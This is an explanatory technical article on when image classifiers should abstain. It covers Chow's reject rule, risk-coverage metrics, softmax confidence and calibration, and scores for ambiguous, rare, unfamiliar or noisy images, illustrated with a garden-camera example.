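# When an image classifier should abstain: outliers, rare classes, unfamiliar inputs and heavy noise

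## What it means for an image classifier to abstain

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to match pictures to labels from many labelled examples. A standard classifier returns a label for every picture, even one unlike anything in its training data. Selective classification, also called classification with a reject option, lets the classifier abstain, which means returning no label.

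C. K. Chow analysed abstention for character-reading machines in 1957 and in more general terms in 1970. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) attribute the recent revival of interest to the spread of applications, and mention medical diagnosis as a field where a wrong prediction does serious harm.

Abstaining can be reasonable when a picture is blurred, when two experts would label it differently, or when it shows something missing from the classifier's list of labels. The classifier is likely to be wrong in all three cases, but they have little else in common. A signal that detects one can miss another, and what should happen after the classifier abstains also differs.

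### A prediction, a score and a threshold

A selective classifier has three parts, which Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write as a classifier $h$, a scoring function $g$ and a threshold $\tau$. The classifier picks a label for the image $x$. The scoring function gives that label a confidence score, higher meaning more trusted. The rule is then

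$$(h,g)(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The performance of a classifier that can abstain is measured by its coverage, the share of images it classifies, and its selective risk, the error rate on those images. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, 2017) gave both measures their usual form for neural networks. Neither means much alone, since a classifier that classifies only one image in a thousand may well have a selective risk of zero. The risk-coverage curve therefore plots selective risk at every coverage, as the threshold moves from strict to lax.

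In this example, a classifier labels photographs from a garden camera as cat, dog, fox, hedgehog or badger. The ten results below are invented and run from the highest score to the lowest. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals that row's score.

| Animal | Answer | Score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 0.99 | 10% | 0/1 = 0 |
| fox | fox | 0.98 | 20% | 0/2 = 0 |
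| dog | dog | 0.96 | 30% | 0/3 = 0 |
| badger | cat | 0.94 | 40% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| cat | cat | 0.91 | 50% | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| hedgehog | hedgehog | 0.88 | 60% | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| fox | fox | 0.85 | 70% | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| fox | dog | 0.74 | 80% | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| dog | dog | 0.66 | 90% | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| hedgehog | cat | 0.52 | 100% | 3/10 = 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the system gives seven answers, one of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.94 removes three correct answers but keeps the wrong one, a badger classified as a cat, so the selective risk rises from 0.14 to 0.25. Abstaining more often only helps if wrong answers tend to score lower than correct ones.

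The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. For a finite set of images it is the average of the last column, here 0.153. A score that ranks images at random has an expected selective risk of 0.30, the overall error rate, at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.30. A perfect score would rank the three errors last, for an AURC of 0.065. Conventions for computing AURC vary a little. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) integrates by trapezoids and divides by the width of the coverage range, so AURCs are comparable only if they are computed the same way.

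AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Here, good and bad mean correct and wrong answers; in other experiments they mean familiar and foreign images. The table has seven correct answers and three errors, and pairing each correct answer with each error gives 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

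The two measures can disagree. AUROC ignores how many errors the classifier makes, so a poor classifier can have a higher AUROC than a good one if its score better separates correct predictions from errors. Ding, Liu and colleagues proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) that for two models of equal accuracy, one model's ROC curve (the curve whose area AUROC measures) dominates the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. The measures are not guaranteed to agree if the curves cross or the accuracies differ.

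AURC, for its part, weights confident errors too heavily. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights. With ten images, an error in the top row counts for $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10} \approx 2.93$ and an error in the bottom row for 0.1, a ratio of about 29. If the badger and the cat in the top row swap scores, AURC rises from 0.153 to 0.337, which is worse than random ranking, although the AUROC of 0.62 is still better than guessing.

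In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found the same thing in real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method with the worse classifier and the worse ranking got the better AURC. Four very confident errors out of 446 had caused the early peaks in the other method's curve, and the images behind such errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of errors among answered images by the total number of images, then averages over coverage. In the garden example it gives 0.11 before the swap, 0.14 after it and 0.165 for random ranking, which is a more sensible order. In a comparison of thirteen confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. AURC is still commonly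 used, so readers of AURC tables may want to check whether a few bad labels could have changed the results.

### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold sit? Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the classic answer, which comes from putting a price on each outcome. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1, and an abstention $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let $p_k$ be the true probability that the image belongs to class $k$. Answering $k$ then has an expected cost of $1 - p_k$, because the answer is wrong with that probability. The cheapest answer is the class with the highest probability, at an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the image shows. So abstention is the cheaper choice when $1 - p_{\max} > c$, that is, when

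$$p_{\max} < 1 - c.$$

Setting $c = 0.1$ treats one error as being as bad as ten abstentions. For an image with a top probability of 0.85, answering then has an expected loss of 0.15 and abstaining has a loss of 0.10, so the system should abstain. The image in the seventh row of the garden table has this score, but the classifier's answer is right, so abstaining on it prevents no error. Over a hundred images with this score, though, answering would give a total loss of about 15, while abstaining would give 10.

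To apply the rule, we only need to know whether the top probability is below $1 - c$, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when $c = 0.2$, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both exceed 0.8. If the abstention cost $c$ is high enough, the classifier never abstains. With five classes, this happens when $c$ is 0.8 or more, because the top probability is always at least 0.2.

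Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate alone. An image exactly at the threshold has a top probability of $1 - c$, so its chance of being misclassified is $c$. If lowering $c$ from 0.11 to 0.10 makes the system reject another 2% of images, those images would have produced errors on about 0.2% of the total. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without any labels. This calculation assumes that the classifier's scores are true probabilities, which the scores of real classifiers are not.

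Many users cannot assign a numerical penalty to abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses two alternatives. One is to fix a maximum selective risk and answer as many images as possible, and the other is to fix a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible. Fixing the coverage is easy in practice. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting the scores on held-out images and setting the threshold at a percentile of them, which is the 30th for a coverage of 70%. Enforcing a maximum risk takes more care, and some procedures certify, with a stated probability, that the threshold keeps the risk below the maximum.

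### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's derivation rests on three assumptions, and all of them fail somewhere in practice.

This rule assumes true probabilities, but a trained network supplies only estimates. Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that errors in the estimates make the rule suboptimal, and that separate thresholds for each class did better on remote-sensing images from several sensors. How much these errors matter depends on how the user sets the threshold. A user who wants 70% coverage needs only the order of the scores to be right, while one who sets $c = 0.1$ and relies on the resulting threshold of 0.9 needs the scores themselves to be accurate. Calibration, the usual fix, adjusts scores after training so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. It can therefore make a threshold based on $c$ reliable, but Rabanser and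 Papernot found that calibration methods that only stretch or squeeze the scale hardly improve the risk-coverage curve, because they leave the order of the images almost unchanged.

The threshold rule assumes that every error has the same loss, 1. A skin classifier that gives "benign" 0.97 and "melanoma" 0.03 clears the 0.9 threshold. But if a missed melanoma has a loss of 20, answering "benign" has an expected loss of 0.6, six times the loss from abstaining. The classifier should still compare the answer with the lowest expected loss against $c$, the loss from abstaining, but the top probability alone no longer determines the decision. Minimizing balanced error, which counts each class equally however few images it has, requires yet another rule.

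*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) states that selective classification by default assumes that test images come from the same source as the training images. When images from a foreign source are mixed in, the best rule for abstaining also needs a density ratio, which measures how much likelier an image is under the foreign source than under the training source. The assumption can fail even without obviously foreign images. *ShiftGuard* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy can already shift on a new test set from nominally the same collection process.

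### The top softmax probability as a stand-in

With true probabilities out of reach, practitioners use the ones the network prints. The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the standard baseline score. *ShiftGuard* notes that in large comparisons, simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat once the classifier is well trained, at least on images like the training images.

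The softmax has a weakness: its denominator sums over only the known classes. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes this explicit by writing the softmax output as the probability of a class *given that* the image belongs to one of the known classes. The probabilities of those classes must therefore sum to 1, whatever the image shows. Suppose a cat gives the garden classifier the logits 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax puts 0.88 on "cat". Now suppose a goat gives the much weaker logits 1, −2, −2, −3 and −3. Each is exactly 3 lower, so the factor $e^{-3}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, and the softmax again puts 0.88 on "cat". The score loses whatever the weak logits might have revealed about an unfamiliar animal. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives real examples, such as a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph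 collection, mistaking a picture of rocks for a baseball.

The experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel show that a score can be misleading when read as a probability but still rank inputs usefully. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave its wrong answers an average top probability of 86%. Its correct answers mostly scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling right from wrong was 97%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in a hundred classes, the error rate was 20.7% and the AUROC was 87%. The digit classifier also gave images of pure random static an average top probability of 91%. A Chow threshold of 0.9 would accept the average static image as a digit, but the AUROC for separating static from digits was still 90%.

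Researchers disagree about how far the order can be trusted. Hendrycks and Gimpel call the baseline surprisingly effective. Bendale and Boult call a threshold on softmax probabilities a relatively weak tool against unknown classes. Narasimhan and colleagues show that such a threshold can reject arbitrarily badly even when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Part of the difference probably comes from the test images, since it is easier to tell static or scenery from handwritten digits or small photographs of objects than to tell one kind of large fish from another.

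### Six kinds of input

The garden camera can meet all the inputs that make abstention worth having, and each puts pressure on a different part of Chow's rule.

An ambiguous picture supports more than one label. For example, a reddish animal walking away from the camera at dusk could be a fox or a dog, and even a zoologist would hesitate. Chow's rule is best suited to this kind of case. If the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, abstaining at $c = 0.1$ is clearly right. But the rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, and a network trained with one firm label per picture may well report 0.95 instead of 0.55.

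An outlier is an unusual image of a class in the training labels, such as a hairless cat. The true probabilities are again hard to estimate, because few training images are similar to it. But the image itself is clear, and an ordinary person could name the animal.

Rare classes are classes with very few training examples. Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues (2021), in *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, describe real data as commonly having a few head classes that supply most of the images and a long tail of classes that supply very few each. If the camera's training set has thousands of cats and a dozen badgers, the classifier can get every badger wrong with little effect on its overall error rate. The assumption that all errors are equally serious is then a poor fit, because someone who put up the camera to look for badgers would mind those errors more. The classifier's probabilities for badgers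 are also less reliable, because they are based on only a dozen pictures.

An unseen class, like the goat, is absent from the training labels, so the classifier's chance of labeling it correctly is zero, regardless of its softmax score. This is an extreme violation of the assumption that test images resemble training images.

The same assumption fails, though less drastically, when known classes appear under new conditions, such as the first snow of the year or a replacement camera with an infrared lamp. This is called covariate shift, which *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs while the labelling rule stays the same. A fox in snow is still a fox, so a correct answer exists and the classifier may find it, but its score may not mean what it did on grass. In tests on satellite imagery under disturbances such as cloud and motion blur, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found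 that confidence no longer separated right from wrong answers well enough to defer the errors. Researchers often call both the goat and the snowy fox "out-of-distribution", a term that doesn't distinguish inputs that have a right answer from those that don't.

Images can also be noisy, because of raindrops on the lens, static from a failing sensor or near darkness. Noise makes test images less like the training images, and heavy noise can also destroy the information that would settle the label. The true probabilities then move back towards how often each animal visits the garden, while the softmax can stay as sharp as it was for the random static. Noise here means accidental damage, not deliberate attacks in which someone changes pixels to force a wrong answer. Bendale and Boult left such attacks out of their experiments because the result would depend mostly on which attacks they chose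 to generate.

### Ambiguity and novelty

An older scheme divides abstention into two kinds, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues describe ambiguity rejection as covering regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between image and label, either because the classes overlap, as with the animal at dusk, or because the chosen type of model is too simple to draw the boundary. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection covers images too unlike anything in the training set. Such images arise because no training set holds every situation, sensors break, conditions change over time, or someone designs an image to deceive the model.

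The division affects which signal to use. A discriminative model, such as an ordinary neural classifier, learns the probability of each label given the image, but not how probable the image itself is. Hendrickx and colleagues argue that it can therefore support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. Detecting novelty requires some model of the training images, such as one based on a new image's distance to its nearest neighbours among them. Such a detector can filter images before they reach the classifier. The argument is slightly overstated, since the top softmax probability separated static from digits with an AUROC of 90%. Unfamiliar images often lower that probability, although nothing in the training ensures that they will.

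Ambiguous pictures are cases for ambiguity rejection, while unseen classes, new conditions and noise are mostly cases for novelty rejection. Outliers and rare classes can be both. The hairless cat, for example, is far from the training pictures and may also be halfway between "cat" and something else in the network's internal features. Older papers sometimes call novelty rejection "outlier rejection", which is confusing because the term can cover both the hairless cat, which has a correct label in the list, and the goat, which doesn't.

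The division also leaves open what to do next. More labelled pictures would help with badgers but not with the animal at dusk. If new pictures are scarce, transfer learning may help by adapting a model trained on a large general dataset to the task. Denoising processes a damaged picture to recover a cleaner one before classification. A hard picture can also go to a bigger model. Rawat and colleagues used a small network to classify the easy images in CIFAR-100 and passed the rest to a large one. At the best setting, the pair matched the large network's accuracy with 45% less computation. A bigger model would not help with the goat if it had the same five labels.

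## Ambiguous images and unusual images of known classes

A classifier should abstain on some images even in an ordinary test set, which comes from the same source as the training data and contains only known classes. Some of these images are ambiguous, like the animal at dusk, and others are outliers, like the hairless cat. The classifier ranks both kinds and the easy images by a single confidence score, and most experiments measure how good this ranking is without separating ambiguous images from outliers.

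### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real score with an imaginary perfect one. Suppose the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all images. A perfect score would rank every correct answer above every error. The system could then accept images without a single mistake until the correct answers ran out, at coverage $a$, and after that it could only add errors. The best possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is therefore

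$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

This curve is called the perfect-ordering upper bound, and the shortfall from it is the selective classification gap. In the garden table, $a$ is 0.7. At 40% coverage, the real accuracy is 0.75 and the bound is 1, so the gap is 0.25. At 80% coverage, the real accuracy is still 0.75 but the bound is 0.875, so the gap is 0.125. The average gap over all ten coverage levels is 0.088, which is also the difference between the table's AURC of 0.153 and the perfect score's 0.065.

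The bound is a harsh standard for ambiguous pictures because the perfect score depends on whether each answer was correct. Suppose a classifier labels 100 indistinguishable pictures of an animal at dusk "fox", when 55 show foxes and 45 show dogs. At 50% coverage the bound is 1, since there are enough foxes to fill the accepted half. But with any score computed from the pictures, the expected accuracy is only 55%, which leaves a gap of 0.45 that a better score could not reduce.

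### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources.

- Some labels are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes errors that nobody could foresee from the image.
- The network may be too limited to learn the right boundary between the classes, and then it gets images wrong that a better model would find easy.
- The score may put images in the wrong order, so that the system accepts hard ones before easy ones.
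- The data are finite. A threshold chosen on 1,000 held-out images to give 70% coverage will typically miss that target by about 1.4 percentage points, and one chosen on 100 images by about 4.6.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the test images may have shifted away from the training images. In their experiments the gap widened as the shift grew.

They also turn the list into an inequality, in which the gap is at most the sum of one term per source. The inequality doesn't hold as printed. The trouble is in the term for a limited model. For a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, let $\eta$ be the true probability of class 1 for an image, and let $\eta_h$ be the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. The terms for ambiguity, limited model and ranking at coverage $c$ are

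$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max(\eta,1-\eta)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_h-\eta|, \qquad \mathbb{E}^{\star}[\eta_h]-\mathbb{E}[\eta_h],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the images that the system accepts and $\mathbb{E}^{\star}$ over the equally large share with the highest $\eta_h$.

The middle term should be zero for a classifier that always gives the best possible answer. If the classifier answers 1, then $\eta_h = \eta$ and the term is zero, even when 1 is a bad answer. If it answers 0, then $\eta_h = 1-\eta$ and the term is $|1-2\eta|$. So for an image with $\eta = 0.1$, correctly choosing class 0 adds 0.8 to the supposed error, while mistakenly choosing class 1 adds nothing.

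The inequality fails in a small example. Suppose every image has $\eta = 0.1$ and the classifier always answers 1. Its accuracy is 10%, and at 10% coverage the perfect-ordering bound is 1, so the gap is 0.9. The ambiguity term is 0.1. The ranking term is zero because all the images are equally hard, and the limited-model term is zero because every answer is 1. The three terms therefore add up to 0.1, which is less than the gap of 0.9. The extended proof in the paper's appendix uses the same definition, and so does *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the work.

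The obvious repair is to measure how much more likely the classifier is to err than the best possible classifier, a difference of $\max(\eta,1-\eta)-\eta_h$. The ambiguity and limited-model terms then add up exactly to the selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, so the inequality now holds, but it would also hold without the ranking term. The five sources are therefore useful as a list of things to check, but not as a way to divide the gap into separate shares. Rabanser and Papernot warn that the sources interact, since a bigger network often makes fewer errors and also ranks them better.

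### Label disagreement and model size

Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of ambiguity on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the two CIFAR photograph sets relabelled by human annotators. They drew separate accuracy-coverage curves for the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels, and report that more label noise consistently meant a lower curve. They got the same result in a simulation where two crescents of points overlapped more and more. The simulation is the cleaner test, because annotators may disagree when a tiny photograph could show a deer or a horse, but also when one of them was in a hurry, which a better photograph would not fix.

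The same pattern appeared in a side experiment on text. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and its average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well humans and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions that are merely hard.

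Rabanser reports a full comparison of three networks on CIFAR-100 that shows the effect of model size. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the average gap and the second is the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between score and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores. Lower is better for both.

| Score | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 (medium) | WideResNet-50 (large) |
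|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

With the plain softmax score (first row), moving from the small network to ResNet-18 cuts the gap by more than half, and moving on to WideResNet-50 barely changes it. Some of this improvement must come from the larger networks making fewer errors, so it does not by itself show that their confidence scores are better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that this measure of the gap also depends on how many errors there are to rank. A score that ranks at random has an average gap of about 0.25 when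 the classifier's error rate is 30%, but only about 0.095 when the error rate is 10%.

Cattelan and Silva propose a normalized AURC to remove most of this effect. It divides the average gap by the average gap of a random score:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

A perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The garden classifier gets 0.088/0.235, or about 0.38.

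### Why calibration rarely changes the ranking

In the table above, temperature scaling cuts the small network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but barely changes the gap, which goes from 0.086 to 0.085. The scores now nearly match the network's actual accuracy, but the system is no better at choosing which images to answer.

Many calibration methods change images' scores without reversing the order of any two images. Isotonic regression, for example, learns a curve that converts each old score into a new one. The curve never slopes downwards, so an image that scored higher than another before calibration can't score lower afterwards. If the user wants 70% coverage, the top 70% of images are the same as before, apart from ties, and so are the errors among them.

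Histogram binning can worsen the ranking by creating ties. It gives every score in a range, say from 0.90 to 0.95, the same calibrated value, which discards any order within that range. Rabanser's thesis had recommended a related binning method and vector scaling, which adjusts the logits class by class, to improve the ranking. The later paper with Papernot advises against histogram binning and vector scaling because other researchers' tests had found that both consistently lowered AUROC.

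Temperature scaling can change the order of images ranked by top probability, but only when there are three or more classes. It divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, so a $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. With two classes, the order can't change because the top probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which one image has logits −2, −3 and −3 and another has logits 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T=1$ their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, but at $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second image now ranks higher. Its second class was already almost level with its top class and had little to gain from the flattening, whereas the first image has two middling classes that both gain a lot.

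Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two images change places only at isolated values of $T$. That is true of each pair, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a pair normally stays swapped after changing places. Moving from $T=1$ to $T=3$ therefore reorders every pair whose crossing point lies in between. The number of such pairs has to be found by experiment, and on CIFAR-100 evidently few of them mattered.

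Improving the ranking requires information that the single top probability doesn't contain. An ensemble gets this information by training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for both an ordinary cat and a hairless one. If four more networks give the ordinary cat the same score, its average stays at 0.9. If two of those four call the hairless cat a dog with equal confidence, its average for "cat" drops to about 0.56. Averaging therefore ranks the hairless cat below the ordinary one, which no rescaling of the first network's scores could do. Self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions, also changes the ranking somewhat.

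In the CIFAR-100 table, ensembles reduced the gap by 24% for the small network, 21% for ResNet-18 and 16% for WideResNet-50. These gains probably overstate the improvement in ranking, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, and fewer errors mean a smaller gap. Cattelan and Silva cite several studies suggesting that ensembles may simply be better classifiers, without being especially good at estimating uncertainty. The distinction may not matter to someone who needs fewer errors among the accepted images, but the added computation will, since five networks take about five times as much as one.

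### Broken confidence scores

The top softmax probability sometimes ranks images so badly that a trivial change to the score helps more than a better network. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers after earlier reports that some of the most accurate ones were poor at detecting their own mistakes. They tuned the scores on 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested on the other 45,000, repeating this for ten random splits.

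The selective risk of EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large and accurate network, never fell below 5% at any coverage, so a user who wanted a 2% error rate could not get it. At low coverage, the risk even rose as the network abstained more. ViT-L/16-384, another large network, reached 2% while classifying 61.9% of the images.

The repair uses only the logits and needs no retraining. It subtracts the average logit $\mu$ from each logit, divides by a measure of the overall size of the result, and takes the largest value as the score:

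$$g(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

The user picks the exponent $p$ by trying several values on held-out labelled images. A large $p$ makes the denominator depend almost entirely on the few largest logits, so a second class with a logit close to the top one lowers the score, while hundreds of classes with small logits hardly affect it.

An invented example shows why that helps. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one image a logit of 7 for the top class and 0 for all the others. The top class is clearly the best match, but its softmax probability is only 0.52 because the other 999 classes together take almost half. For a second image, the two best classes have logits of 12 and 11.5 and the rest have 0. These two classes are nearly tied, yet the top probability is 0.62, so with the softmax score, the ambiguous image would be accepted before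 the clear one. The repaired scores with $p=4$ put the images in the right order, at about 1.00 for the clear image and 0.86 for the ambiguous one. Temperature scaling with $T=0.5$ would also work here, giving 0.999 and 0.73.

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the repair lowered the normalized AURC from 0.440 to 0.169 and let the network reach a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. Even the plain difference between the two largest logits, which needs no tuning, scored 0.194. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved by a meaningful amount, but the new score made some others worse. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, went from 0.184 to 0.202. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend comparing the two scores on held-out images and keeping the softmax score where it does better. The check needs little data, since fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune $p$ close to its best value.

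These results also qualify the claim that temperature scaling does little. When Cattelan and Silva chose $T$ in the usual way, to make the probabilities fit the labels, the normalized AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL fell from 0.440 to 0.351. When they chose $T$ to minimize AURC directly, it fell to 0.196. VGG16 did not improve with either method. So temperature scaling can reorder many images if the original order is bad enough and the user tunes $T$ for ranking. The CIFAR-100 networks in Rabanser's thesis were probably more like VGG16 in this respect.

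The cause is less certain. In this collection, the networks with very high top probabilities tended to rank well and the ones that needed repair were underconfident, although researchers often blame overconfidence for bad abstention. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training tricks that soften the labels. Label smoothing trains the network to put a little probability on every wrong class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. They did not test this by training networks with and without the tricks.

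After the repair, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its place in the AURC ranking, with a rank correlation very close to 1. More accurate networks also tended to have a lower normalized AURC, which the number of errors explains less easily than it explains AURC. This supports Rabanser and Papernot's view that better models rank their predictions better. A bad risk-coverage curve is therefore no reason to reject an accurate network before trying a different confidence score.

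All of these scores still depend only on the differences between the logits. The logits for the cat and the goat from the garden camera differed by exactly 3 in every class, so subtracting the average makes them identical, and the two images get the same repaired scores. The scores also can't recover information about how unusual an image is if the network encoded it in earlier layers but lost it before the logits, and this matters for outliers.

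### Measuring how unusual an image is

Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, start from the point that low confidence has two quite different explanations. The image may be ambiguous, or the training data may contain little like it. They call the second property atypicality and measure it as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log p(x \mid y),$$

where $p(x\mid y)$ is how probable the image $x$ is among images of class $y$. An image is atypical if it is improbable even for the class that suits it best. The dusk animal could be perfectly typical by this measure, if the camera takes many such pictures, while the hairless cat should be atypical however clear the photograph is.

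Nobody can estimate such probabilities well from raw pixels, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class's training images and calculate how improbable a new image's features are under each distribution.

They then grouped test images by atypicality and found that accuracy fell and overconfidence grew as the images became more atypical. They found the same for atypical classes, meaning those with few training examples. The finding on images matters more for abstention because it means that a top probability of 0.9 is less trustworthy on an unusual image than on a common one, yet a confidence threshold treats both the same.

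Their correction multiplies the log-probabilities by a factor that depends on the image's atypicality, adds an adjustment for each class, and rescales the result into probabilities. The effect is like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every image. Two images that both start with a score of 0.9 can end up with different scores, so this method, unlike isotonic regression, can move outliers down the ranking. On datasets with balanced classes, the correction improved calibration across the atypicality groups. When the training classes were very unequal in size, it also raised accuracy. These results are promising for abstention but don't demonstrate that the correction improves it, because better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking, as the CIFAR-100 table shows.

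The measure is also limited because it relies on features from the same network that makes the mistakes. If the network places the hairless cat squarely among the dogs, the picture counts as a typical dog under $a(x)$ and the score does not flag it.

### Does feature distance find errors?

A simpler way to measure unusualness is feature distance, the distance between an image's features and those of known examples. *ShiftGuard* tests one version on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 whose accuracy is 92.9%. The network describes each image with 512 features. The method first puts all 512 on a common scale, using a separate set of 1,000 labelled images, and averages the features of the correctly classified ones in each class to get a centre $c_y$ for that class. For a new image with scaled features $u(x)$ and predicted class $\hat y$, the distance is

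$$d(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{512}\,\lVert u(x) - c_{\hat y}\rVert^2}.$$

Misclassified test images had a larger average distance than correctly classified ones (0.714 against 0.558). But distance was much worse than the top softmax probability at separating errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.923. The 5,000 images ranked most reliable by distance included 48 errors, compared with 8 when ranked by softmax probability.

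The difference matters more when the user needs a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* looks for thresholds that keep the error rate below 5% with 95% statistical confidence. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, the system could answer 84.8% of the test images using softmax confidence and 62.0% using distance. With 250 labelled images, it could answer 70.8% using softmax confidence, but no distance threshold met the requirement.

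Adding distance to a confidence-based error predictor made it worse at separating errors from correct predictions, even though distance and confidence were only moderately correlated, at about 0.39. *ShiftGuard* fits a logistic regression to predict errors from softmax probability, distance and entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability over the classes. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.881, clearly below the 0.924 of the same regression without distance. Oddly, the combined score was slightly better calibrated, which is another case where calibration and ranking did not improve together.

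The combined score did worse than top probability alone, even though the regression could have ignored distance by giving it a weight of zero. *ShiftGuard* suggests that the fitting procedure is partly responsible, because logistic regression is fitted to produce accurate error probabilities rather than the best ranking of images. Most images have top probabilities very close to 1, where small differences still help the ranking and a noisy distance term can easily reorder the images. The error counts are consistent with this explanation, since the combined score lost most among the most trusted images and had almost caught up at 90% coverage. But nobody has tested the explanation, and a different way of combining the signals might avoid the loss.

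This result is weaker evidence against using atypicality than the numbers alone suggest. The experiment used one dataset, one network and one training run, and its distance measure ignores correlations between features and treats each class as a single cluster. A class with several distinct types of image, such as cats' faces and whole cats seen from the side, may have a centre that resembles none of them. The distribution that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit does at least account for the correlations.

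Dogs labelled as cats and cats labelled as dogs were the two most common confusions, making up 133 of the 708 errors. Many of those pictures probably lie near the boundary between two crowded classes, where the competing probabilities are informative but distance from one class's centre isn't. *ShiftGuard* shows that this distance is a poor detector of ordinary errors. It doesn't measure how well distance would detect outliers such as hairless cats, because its test doesn't separate outliers from other errors.

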